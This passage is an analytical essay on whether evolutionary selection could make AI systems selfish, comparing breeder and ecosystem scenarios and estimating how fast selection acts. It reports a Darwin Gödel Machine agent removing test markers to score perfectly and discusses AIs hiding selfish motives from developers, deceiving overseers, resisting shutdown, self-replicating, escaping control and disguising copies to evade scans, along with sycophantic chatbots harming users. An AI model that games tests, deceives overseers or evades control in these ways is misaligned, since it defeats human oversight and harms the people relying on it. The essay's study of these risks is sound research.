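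He also lists several things the model leaves out. Its AIs do not communicate, form coalitions or change how they design successors in response to rivals or to people. They also cannot merge two programs or reuse parts of an earlier one, which developers of real AI systems do all the time.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to what Cowen asked for, because people in its model respond to what AIs do. An AI that helps people has fewer resources left to copy itself. But AIs that share weights and computers can all fail at once, and people may then choose to restore the ones that helped them. Selection can therefore favour helpfulness as a kind of insurance against shared failures. Helpfulness loses this value if people cannot tell which AIs were helpful, or if AIs learn to recover by themselves.

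### Selection, learning and search compared

In a companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), the same researchers ask how much design speeds up adaptation. In each generation of their model, every individual chooses between two actions. The environment, which is the same for everyone, determines which action succeeds. Individuals that choose that action reproduce, and the rest leave no offspring.

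If the first action succeeds 60% of the time, a lineage that always chooses it will die out the first time that action fails. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if 60% of its members choose the first action and 40% the second. Lo and Zhao use the term "growth regret" for the growth a population loses by departing from this split.

They then change the environment, so that the first action succeeds 60% of the time instead of 40%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new ideal way, and the others still behave in the old one. The population can adapt by three mechanisms:

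- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the better lineage outgrows the other.
- In Lamarckian evolution, selection continues, but members of the worse lineage also learn. Each generation closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behaviour and the ideal, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
- In agent-directed evolution, the worse lineage also generates several variants of its behaviour in each generation. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, an outside evaluator picks the best, and learning then improves it further.

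Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations in which learning closed 10% of the gap per generation and a variant could close up to half. These are the average numbers of generations the population needed:

| Growth regret left | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

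Darwinian evolution is slow mostly because the better lineage starts so rare. It grows about 8% faster per generation than the other, so it needs roughly 114 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population. If no individual had the new behaviour at the start, Darwinian evolution would never produce it, because the model has no mutation, but the other two mechanisms would still work. The comparison therefore depends partly on the starting frequency chosen for the better behaviour.

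With these numbers, learning and selection together are faster in the long run than selection alone only if learning closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. When learning closes only 1%, the population needs 223 generations to reduce its regret to 1%, compared with 145 under selection alone. Learning can slow the population down because it gradually makes the two lineages alike, which leaves less variation for selection to act on. Design leaves the selection term unchanged within a generation but can shrink it in later generations by removing differences between variants.

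Trying more variants always helps, but each additional one helps less, because even the best variant can close only half the gap. If each variant uses a twentieth of the resources of a generation of learning, then with these settings, adapting takes the fewest resources with five variants per generation.

Agent-directed evolution also includes selection, since the evaluator keeps one variant and discards the rest. With ten variants, the average variant closes 25% of the gap and the best closes about 45%. Proposing changes in the right direction therefore contributes 25 percentage points, choosing the best variant contributes another 20, and learning adds about 5. An analyst who counted only the finished successors would assign all 50 points to the transmission term, while counting the rejected variants as well would move 20 of those points to the selection term. The same choice about what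 to count arises when AI developers train many candidate models and release one. Much of what looks like design from outside a company may be selection inside it, controlled by humans or by an AI.

These results all assume that learning and search move behaviour in the right direction. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. In that case, the lineage approaches the wrong target just as quickly, and generating more variants gets it there sooner. They cite an agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use because it had removed the markers the test used to detect made-up use.

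Selection can eventually correct such a mistake, because reproduction in the model depends on actual success rather than the evaluator's opinion. But it corrects small mistakes very slowly. If the evaluator aimed for 55% instead of 60%, the correct lineage would grow only about 0.5% faster per generation than the mistaken one, and would need roughly 1,800 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population. Selection also needs a better lineage to favour, and there might be none if every developer relied on the same flawed test.

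## Does it matter that people do the selecting?

A flawed test can favour the wrong AI models, but people usually choose the test and decide which models to release. Animal breeders make similar decisions, and Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with them. He distinguished three kinds of selection:

- In methodical selection, breeders have a goal for the breed, such as a pigeon with more tail feathers, and mate the birds that come closest to it.
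- In unconscious selection, people keep and breed from the animals they like best, without meaning to change the breed.
- In natural selection, nobody chooses.

Darwin illustrated unconscious selection with two English farmers who kept Leicester sheep from the same stock. After fifty years their flocks looked like different varieties, although neither farmer had tried to change the breed. Boudry and Friederich explain that Darwin used such cases to lead his readers gradually from the breeder's work to selection without a breeder.

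A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the most obedient one is selecting methodically. A customer who switches to a friendlier assistant only wants a better assistant today. If millions of customers do the same, and developers build on the popular models, later models may be friendlier. This is unconscious selection. Much of the dispute about AI concerns it, because people make every choice without planning the overall result.

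### Hendrycks's inference to selfishness

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) defines selfishness as egoistic or nepotistic behaviour, in which an agent spreads its own information, or that of its relatives, at the expense of others. An AI's relatives would include systems made from the same weights. An agent can be selfish in this sense without having bad intentions.

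In Hendrycks's main example, one company's agent must never break the law, while another's need only avoid getting caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options and some extra ones, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and rival companies to adopt agents like it. Agents that deceived their overseers, gained power or made themselves hard to switch off would do better still. Animals help one another mainly when they are related or can expect a favour in return, but Hendrycks doubts that these reasons would lead very advanced AIs to help people.

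Having more options is not always an advantage, though. A bank would rather hire an assistant that will not steal than one that steals only when it won't be caught. If customers can tell the two apart, having fewer options helps the honest assistant spread.

A commenter on *AI and Evolution*, a forum post about Hendrycks's paper, separates evolutionary selfishness, which concerns a system's effect on the spread of copies, from functional selfishness, which concerns what the system cares about. An AI that cared about human welfare might not lose to one that put all its resources into copying itself, because an AI that depends on people for computers may get more computers by helping them.

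The commenter also thinks Hendrycks underrates group selection, in which groups of cooperators outgrow groups of selfish individuals. Suppose two companies each run 100 agents, some of which share useful information while others hoard it:

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharers at the start | 80 | 20 |
| Hoarders at the start | 20 | 80 |
| Successors per sharer | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Successors per hoarder | 2.2 | 1.2 |
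| Sharers afterwards | 160 | 20 |
| Hoarders afterwards | 44 | 96 |

Hoarders become more common within each company, but sharers rise from 50% to 56% of all agents because company A grows faster. For this to continue, sharers must recognise one another and keep most hoarders out. Even then, agents that cooperated with each other might not cooperate with people.

Hendrycks does not distinguish between natural and artificial selection when he predicts what AIs will be like. According to Boudry and Friederich, an appendix to his paper justifies this by saying that the distinction has little "theoretical importance" in biology. They agree that breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as well as natural selection does.

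### Why dogs are not wolves

Boudry and Friederich object that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting traits. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Domestication is a matter of degree, and many biologists consider house cats only partly domesticated because most cats choose their own mates. AI systems are thoroughly domesticated by this standard. For example, GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models and made slightly altered copies of itself.

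Dogs vary in aggression and pass some of it on to their puppies, and people have often killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions all hold here, yet selection has made many breeds meek and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches from one meaning of "natural selection" to another. He uses the minimal meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AI. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. The conclusion follows only if selection on AI is blind too, or if selection under human control also tends to produce selfishness.

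This is a good objection to Hendrycks's inference, but it does not show that domesticated AIs will be safe, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could similarly select AI systems for how well they kill. Those systems would still count as domesticated because the army would control their reproduction.

An intelligent AI might also undermine its own domestication. If it understood that developers were looking for selfishness, it could hide any selfish motives until after its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation is nearly circular, since an AI would already need to be selfish to have a reason to hide such motives. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They are right that selection does not explain the first selfish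 motive. But training could produce that motive for some other reason, and developers relying on flawed tests would then keep the AIs that were best at hiding it.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems reproduced without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, some would probably seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this AI "going feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. But escaping human control would not necessarily make selection blind, because intelligent AIs might plan their own successors.

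### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more worried analysis, *Evolvable AI*, in the journal PNAS. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control.

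Boudry thinks this is essentially the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. He responded in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which quotes many of the paper's arguments. The two sides disagree mainly about how easily a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem.

Müller and colleagues point out that when a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, competitors and ordinary users all influence which versions spread. The developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replies that it looks like the history of dogs and crops, which thousands of people bred for different purposes without coordinating. He argues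 that this variety makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish in the same way.

His reply works best for traits on which people's preferences differ. If poets download models that write elaborately and programmers download models that write plainly, their choices partly cancel out. But both groups may need models small enough to run on their own computers, in which case small models spread in both. Persuasiveness might also spread if it made all kinds of people more likely to keep a model. Having many breeders therefore doesn't prevent convergence on traits that help a model with most of them.

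**Breeding for intelligence.** People have bred farm animals and crops for traits such as fur colour, the taste of milk and the size of corn stalks, which hardly affect how easily people can control them. Müller and colleagues expect people to select AI for cognitive capacity instead, which would reduce the cognitive advantage that lets people stay in control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. He sees no reason why greater ability alone would produce a desire to dominate.

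Both points can be true. Greater ability need not lead an AI to attempt escape, but it does make an attempt more likely to succeed. Chess programs are weak evidence about whether an attempt would succeed, because skill at chess doesn't help a program deceive an overseer or break into a computer.

**Containment.** Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove evolving AI would favour variants that evade removal, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose each scan deletes 99% of ordinary copies of an escaped program but only 90% of disguised copies. If 0.1% of copies are disguised at first, disguised copies make up about 1% of those left after one scan, 9% after two and 50% after three.

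The scans can still eradicate the program. If nothing makes new copies between scans, three of them reduce a million copies to about two, even though the disguise becomes much more common. To maintain its numbers, the disguised variant must multiply tenfold between scans, and the ordinary variant a hundredfold. Imperfect containment fails when the hardest variant to detect multiplies faster than people can remove it. Boudry agrees that feral AIs would be difficult to eliminate but expects a continuing arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of the world.

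Müller and colleagues want people to prevent such an outbreak. Their main recommendation, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is to keep AI reproduction under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Such control would be very hard to maintain over a model whose weights are published, since the developer cannot control who copies them.

### The exchange of July 2026

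PNAS later published a shortened version of Boudry's argument as a commentary. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?*

Their broadest disagreement is about precaution. Müller and colleagues cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that policy should address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, and some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm. In his view, excessive caution about nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and opposition to genetically modified rice left children with vitamin A deficiency. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

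This matters less for self-replicating agents than for AI in general. Boudry, like Müller and colleagues, supports banning their release, and few people would lose anything useful from a ban. People would lose much more from central control over the reproduction of every AI system, so that policy needs a stronger argument than the possibility of disaster alone.

Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because evaluators will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. They add that making a system more useful can make it harder to control. Boudry replies that breeders have always judged by outward traits, and that for thousands of years they chose dogs by looks and behaviour while knowing nothing about genes.

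The history of dogs shows that people can domesticate something they do not understand, but not that they can detect rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. At ten million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily. A vicious dog can hurt only a few people, whereas a rare fault in an AI model is present in every copy.

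Müller and colleagues argue that it does not matter whether selection or training produced an AI's ability to deceive. An AI that can deceive people gains leverage over them, which could help it acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation, and so begin uncontrolled evolution. Boudry repeats that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, and thinks language models only imitate deceptive people. This does not answer the argument about leverage, because a model playing the part of an escaping AI could make a working copy of itself without any stake in the result.

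Müller and colleagues also point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, sometimes without explicit instructions. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but say the ability could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had long evolved in wild animals, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues reply that he misread them, and that they meant scientists already knew the conceivable routes by which new animal diseases reach people and stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped them all, and suspects that feral AIs would be equally hard to predict. If he is right about that, it is a reason to restrict self-replication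 in general instead of trying to identify each dangerous type of AI in advance.

The July reply does not address Boudry's argument that many independent breeders are still breeders. The argument still matters because it concerns AI as people use it now, while much of the rest of the exchange is about systems that might escape later.

### Harm without selfishness

Both sides devote much of their argument to whether AI will become selfish. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject that emphasis in their *Philosophy of Science* article *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (2026). They still regard evolving AI as dangerous, and Pilgrim and colleagues list them among the researchers who warn that AI systems may evolve in uncontrolled ways.

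The thesis fits several cases well. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment, charging agents for each token made their answers shorter and usually wrong, although no agent was pursuing its own interests. A military system bred for killing could be dangerous even if it obeyed every order. If harm can arise in these ways, selection on AIs could be unsafe even if it does not make them selfish. That also makes the example of dogs less reassuring, because obedience protects people only from harm the owner does not want.

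*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) starts from an optimistic view of AI but reaches a similar position. It argues that people select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive and sycophantic, so there is no reason to expect it to want to enslave or exterminate humanity. But a submissive chatbot may confirm a user's unrealistic beliefs, and the paper cites cases in which people became paranoid or psychotic, or killed themselves, after a chatbot encouraged them.

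Boudry is more confident that selection by people favours safety. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, he argues that companies have an incentive to provide safe, accurate AI if that is what consumers want, and that they rush to correct chatbots that behave dangerously. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he adds that models have scored better on alignment tests over time, and cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has encouraged companies to build better alignment tools.

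Aviation provides some support for this. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed. Airlines that neglected safety risked losing passengers, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Regulation and better engineering also helped. But plane crashes are widely reported, while someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice may never learn that it was bad.

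In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to compete for the approval of customers, voters and social media users, all simulated by other language models. Sales rose by 6.3%, but deceptive marketing rose by 14%. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models became more deceptive even when instructed to be truthful. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the models' harmful behaviour increased although they were trained for audience approval.

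The experiment shows that approval and honesty can conflict. It does not show that real buyers prefer deceptive models, because the simulated customers never used the products and could not ask for refunds. The selection was also among answers during training, not among models in a market. The fictional clients in Ying and colleagues' bidding experiment also could not punish cheats.

Evidence from real users is mixed. Companies retrain models after public scandals, which supports Boudry's argument. But the users who campaigned for the return of GPT-4o were selecting for a companion they valued, and some may not have seen its flattery as a fault.

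The same buyers can select for or against honesty, depending on how easily they can verify what an AI tells them. Suppose customers choose between a flattering assistant and an honest one. Of those who never check the advice, 60% prefer the flattering one, compared with only 10% of those who do check. The honest assistant then gets 55% of the market if 30% of customers check, but 45% if only 10% check. The two assistants split the market evenly if 20% check.

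In Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI, human help can give AI an evolutionary incentive to benefit people, but only if people direct that help towards aligned behaviour, and the opportunity may be temporary. Harris's result on deception likewise depends on evaluators rewarding AIs that mislead them. The claim that buyers select for safe traits is therefore plausible for faults that buyers notice and dislike, but doubtful for other faults.

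### What blind selection would require

An AI that copied itself would not automatically undergo natural selection. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers could not succeed humans by evolving unless they replicated without human intervention and kept getting better at it. If an escaped model made a million exact copies of its weights and instructions, there would be no differences among them for selection to act on.

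Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because these viruses may become common or rare but change only when a person writes a new version.

Boudry mentions that some computer viruses change their own code to avoid detection. They usually encrypt the main program differently in each copy, so that antivirus software cannot recognise it by its appearance. The copies vary, and a scanner may catch some and miss others. But if each copy gets a new disguise at random, it does not inherit the one that worked for its parent. The variation lets the virus survive, but improvements cannot accumulate without heredity.

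Tierra, a computer simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, had everything these viruses lack. Its organisms were short programs that copied themselves into other parts of a computer's memory. Ray wrote the first one, which had 80 instructions. The system occasionally changed instructions at random, and the programs passed these changes on to their copies. When the memory filled, the system deleted programs, usually the oldest first. The programs therefore competed for memory and processing time, and Ray did not choose which to keep.

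Parasites soon appeared, some with only 45 instructions. They could not copy themselves alone, so they used their neighbours' copying instructions, and their shorter code took less time to copy. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs became hyper-parasites, which took over the parasites' processing time to copy themselves. Müller and colleagues use Tierra as an example of an ecosystem scenario. Tierra shows that blind selection in a computer can produce selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, even in programs far too simple to want anything.

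Ray had set up the conditions for this on purpose, and he kept the programs inside a simulated computer. Escaped AI systems would need their own source of heritable variation. They might fine-tune themselves, or rewrite their prompts and memory files, and pass the changes on. Some of these changes would also have to affect how well the copies spread. The Darwin Gödel Machine has such heritable variation, but its designers set the tests that decide which agents become parents.

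Selection can work without competition for scarce resources, but a program gains little by taking resources from others if it can get all it needs without doing so. Escaped AIs that competed for a limited number of computers would be much more likely to evolve ways of displacing each other and evading the computers' owners.

Feral AI would also start from domesticated models. A commenter on Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs keep many traits that people bred into their ancestors, and are less hostile to humans than wolves are. Escaped models might similarly stay helpful until selection eroded that trait. Boudry is also reassured that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. This is a low standard of safety, since smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people without endangering the species.

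### Measuring whether an AI can evolve

The difference between a breeder scenario and an ecosystem is useful to regulators only if they can tell which one they are dealing with. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the whole system around a model. An assessor would look for five properties, which two familiar kinds of system have to different degrees:

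| Property | Chatbot on a company's website | Agent that edits its own files and runs commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creates new instances by itself | No | Possible, if it can reach other computers |
| Passes on changes | Only if the developer uses them in a successor | Yes, through memory, prompts or code |
| Produces variation | Mostly through the developer | Yes, by rewriting its files |
| Faces selection pressures | Yes, from users and the market | Yes, from users, tests or rewards |
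| Has access to outside systems | Usually little | Often a browser, command line or cloud account |

Nearly every commercial AI faces some selection pressure, so selection pressure alone does little to identify the dangerous cases. The other properties, such as variation and reproduction, matter most in combination. Some systems have only one of these two, such as an agent that rewrites its memory but cannot start another instance, or a program that starts only exact copies of itself. Rana and Singh think assessing AI systems for these properties is becoming urgent because of systems such as Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and sub-agents while it works.

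They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and settings. Hugging Face has voluntary tags that name a model's parent, but the proposed records would be compulsory and would include the parts of an agent outside its weights. If the records also showed how many successors each version had, researchers could use the Price equation to separate the spread of a deceptive variant from the changes developers made to it.

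Rana and Singh would allow an agent to be released only under specific limits. It could not acquire cloud computers by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would run in an isolated environment and carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. An independent party would log the agent's high-risk actions, and the developer would have to test in advance whether the agent still accepted being shut down in unfamiliar conditions.

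Most of these limits are yes-or-no rules, and Rana and Singh do not say how much variation or heredity would be too much. A numerical measure might help with borderline cases. For example, a regulator could estimate how many further instances each instance starts, on average, without human approval. If the average stays below one, the lineage will eventually die out unless people restart it, and if it rises above one, the lineage can grow on its own. This measure would not detect the harms of ordinary breeding. A chatbot that became popular by flattering its users could score zero, because people would have approved every copy.

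## How fast could selection act compared with training and releases?

If a tendency to flatter users could spread through the world's chatbots in a year, regulators would have little time to respond, but if it took fifty years, developers would probably redesign every chatbot many times before then. The speed of selection depends on how long a generation lasts, how much the variants differ in fitness, and how often new heritable variants appear. Without new variants, selection stops once only the fittest variant is left, as Fisher's theorem implies.

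### How long does replacement take?

Suppose a population consists of two variants, A and B, and A's share is p. In each generation, selection multiplies A's share by A's fitness divided by the average fitness, and B's share by B's fitness divided by the same average. The average cancels when one share is divided by the other. The odds of A, p/(1 − p), therefore grow each generation by a factor r, which is A's fitness divided by B's. In logarithms,

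ln(odds after t generations) = ln(odds at the start) + t × ln r

A variant with a 1% share has odds of 1 to 99, and one with a 99% share has odds of 99 to 1. To get from one to the other, the odds must grow 9,801-fold, and the natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2. The number of generations is therefore

t = 9.2 / ln r

If A leaves 10% more copies than B per generation, replacement takes about 96 generations, or 16 years at one generation every two months. If A leaves twice as many, it takes about 13 generations, or 2.2 years. With a 1% advantage, it would take about 924 generations, or 154 years. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because they assume exact copying and a constant advantage.

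Much of the time passes while the variant is still rare. With a 10% advantage and two-month generations, A takes more than four years to grow from 1% to 10% of the population. Anyone who monitored only the most popular models would miss this stage.

### Can many generations fit into minutes?

Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters, not the amount of time, and that several AI generations could be "squeezed into a matter of minutes". He expects millions or billions could pass in a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations would last about 42 minutes each, and a billion about 2.5 seconds each.

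A model file of 100 billion weights at 16 bits each takes less than three minutes to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. But selection requires variation, which identical copies lack. A generation matters for selection only if it includes a change and some test of that change, and the test is often the slow part.

Hendrycks also imagines AIs that edit their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. If an AI makes 1,000 edits in an hour and customers then use the result for a month, the market has selected only once, because customers never saw the intermediate versions. Software that tested every edit and kept only the helpful ones could carry out 1,000 rounds of selection in that hour, but those rounds would favour whatever the software measured.

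He anticipates the objection that such rapid change would destroy heredity, and answers that each version still resembles the one before it. This is true, but if customers judge only every thousandth version, selection depends on how closely versions 1,000 edits apart resemble each other. If each edit preserves 99.9% of what makes a model distinctive, only 37% is left after 1,000 edits.

His claim is therefore most plausible for things that a computer can change and score quickly. Prompts qualify if the task has a checkable answer. In the 25-round arithmetic market, for example, a round took little longer than a model needs to multiply two numbers. Weights can also qualify in some training procedures, since an evolution strategy makes and scores a new set of noisy copies of the weights in every round.

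Ideas can also go through generations quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its agents had produced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Lo and Zhao compare the search to evolution because the agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate results and built on the promising ones. The search took about 88 hours, and writing the proof in a form that a computer could check took another 17. If approaches lasted an hour on average, which is only a guess, there was time for about 88 generations. That would be enough for six successive approaches, each with a twofold advantage over the last, to take over the whole search.

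The claim is false for today's flagship models, the most capable ones a company sells, because training and testing them takes far longer than minutes. It is even further from true for architectures and companies.

### Generation times for each unit

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the release dates of leading models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 in July 2026, with five numbered versions in between. The gaps between versions averaged 56 days and ranged from 28 to 98. Anthropic averaged 71 days per version from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026. Two months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the current release cycle.

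The estimate depends on what counts as a new generation. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and GPT-5 29 months later, so counting only whole-number versions would make a generation more than ten times as long. Hendrycks notes a similar difference in web browsers, which get small repairs every week but change substantially over years. Version numbers also can't be used to tell whether a developer trained the old weights further or started again.

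The evidence is rougher for the other units. The mixture-of-experts designs described earlier appeared at about one a year between 2020 and 2025. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic about five years after OpenAI was founded, which gives one example of a generation time for firms. A fine-tuned model may take hours to train, but other developers need time to find it, try it and build on it, so the table uses an assumed generation time of one month. The assumed time for a prompt that software scores is ten minutes.

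| Unit | Length of a generation | Time from 1% to 99% with a 10% advantage | Time from 1% to 99% with a twofold advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt, scored by software | 10 minutes (assumed) | 16 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 month (assumed) | 8 years | 1.1 years |
| Flagship release | 2 months | 16 years | 2.2 years |
| Architecture | 1 year | 96 years | 13 years |
| Firm | 5 years | 480 years | 66 years |

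The same unit can have very different generation times in different settings. If a company rewrites its chatbot's prompt only once a month, after reading that month's complaints, the prompt's generation time is a month.

A model can stay in service for much longer than the time between releases. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and first retired it in August 2025, almost 15 months later. In between, it released o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3. A model can have successors long before it retires, just as people have children long before they die, so this overlap doesn't necessarily slow selection. It does give customers more versions to choose from, including old ones.

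Customers can also change the mix of models between releases by switching. Suppose that model A keeps 95% of its customers each month and model B keeps 90%, and that those who leave choose between the two in proportion to the customers each has kept. The ratio of A's customers to B's then grows by about 5.6% a month, so A takes 14 years to go from 1% to 99% of the market. If everyone who leaves one model instead moves to the other, A goes from 1% to half the market within nine months but levels off at two-thirds, because its own customers keep leaving too. To predict how fast one model will replace another, we therefore need to know where departing customers go as well as what percentage leave.

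Developers can switch users to a new model much faster than users would switch on their own. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it made the new model the default in ChatGPT, so millions of users changed models without comparing them. If the new version counts as each deployment's successor, this switch is transmission change, and the replacement formula doesn't apply to it.

**Growth of firms.** Firms rarely reproduce, so differences in their growth rates may be a better measure of selection than how often they start new firms. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, the faster-growing one would have 90% of their combined revenue after about two years.

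These growth rates also provide a rare example of Fisher's theorem in the AI industry. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and Todd puts the annualised figure for 2026 at eightfold. Total growth speeds up as the faster company makes up more of the total, even if neither company's own growth rate changes. If two companies made up the market, one growing 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, total growth of 4.7-fold in one year would rise to about sixfold in the next. The rest of the rise to eightfold would have to come from changes within companies, other companies, or an unusually good few months. The figures don't show which of Anthropic's traits caused its growth, so they can't establish selection for any particular trait.

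### Chance among a handful of models

The replacement formula ignores drift, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts but not for a few flagship models. Selection takes about 1/s generations to make much difference to the odds of a variant with advantage s. In a population of N, drift alone usually eliminates one of two variants within roughly N generations. Chance therefore largely decides the outcome when s is smaller than about 1/N, which is about 17% for six models.

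The Moran model, a standard model of drift, makes this more precise. At each step, one member of the population, chosen at random, disappears, and a copy of a member chosen in proportion to fitness takes its place. If i of the N members belong to variant A, the chance that A eventually takes over is

(1 − r⁻ⁱ) / (1 − r⁻ᴺ)

When half the population starts as A, the chances are:

| A's advantage | 6 models | 1,000 models |
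| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 51% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% | More than 99.9% |
| Twofold | 89% | More than 99.9% |

Among six models, the variant with a 10% advantage has only a slightly better than even chance of taking over. A single new variant with the same advantage takes over a population of six about 21% of the time, compared with 17% if it had no advantage. Even in a population of 1,000, it dies out ten times in eleven, usually while it is still rare.

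It is not obvious which number to use for N, but drift depends on how many independent decisions determine which variants spread. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, at the upper bound and if they run on cheap models. Drift could still matter among that many agents, because many would share the same weights, and a lawsuit against one developer or a botched launch could affect hundreds of millions at once. When millions of customers choose separately, chance has little effect on a model's share of use. It can have more effect on which flagship weights or recipes get built on, because only a few companies make that decision.

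Developers don't retire models at random, and a company usually keeps improving its own models even when a rival's are better. This protects some lineages from selection as well as from dying out by bad luck.

The differences between leading models are often small as well. In another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This estimate is about capability, not fitness. But if combining many benchmarks leaves this much doubt about which model is better, buyers will often choose between them for other reasons, such as price, an existing contract or which one they tried first.

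### The pace of designed improvement

Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Between March 2023 and February 2025, the best score among models without special training in reasoning rose by about 6 points a year. The best score among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 2.3 points per release if releases come every two months.

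Selection among existing models could hardly keep up with training and releases. In mid-August 2026, eight developers had a model with a score above 155. Their best models scored from 155.2 to 162.5 and averaged 157.7. If customers were evenly divided among these eight models and then all moved to the best one, the average would rise by 4.8 points, and selection could add nothing more without new models. At the current trend, developers achieve the same gain in about four months.

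Less extreme selection would have a much smaller effect. If a model gained 5% more copies per release cycle for each extra point on the index, the covariance term in the Price equation would be about 0.35 points per cycle, or roughly a seventh of the designed improvement. The 5% is an assumption, but selection would add only about 1.4 points per cycle even if the figure were 20%.

Prices show the same imbalance. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that since 2023 the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, costs across the industry fall 20% in about a month, so a model that costs 20% less than an equally good rival is about a month ahead. Customers who switch to it save money, but the rival's next version may well be cheaper than either.

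These comparisons treat design as more independent of selection than it is, since companies compete partly by copying what sells and discarding weak candidates before release. They are also about capability and price, which developers work hard to improve. Selection could have more influence on traits that developers don't measure.

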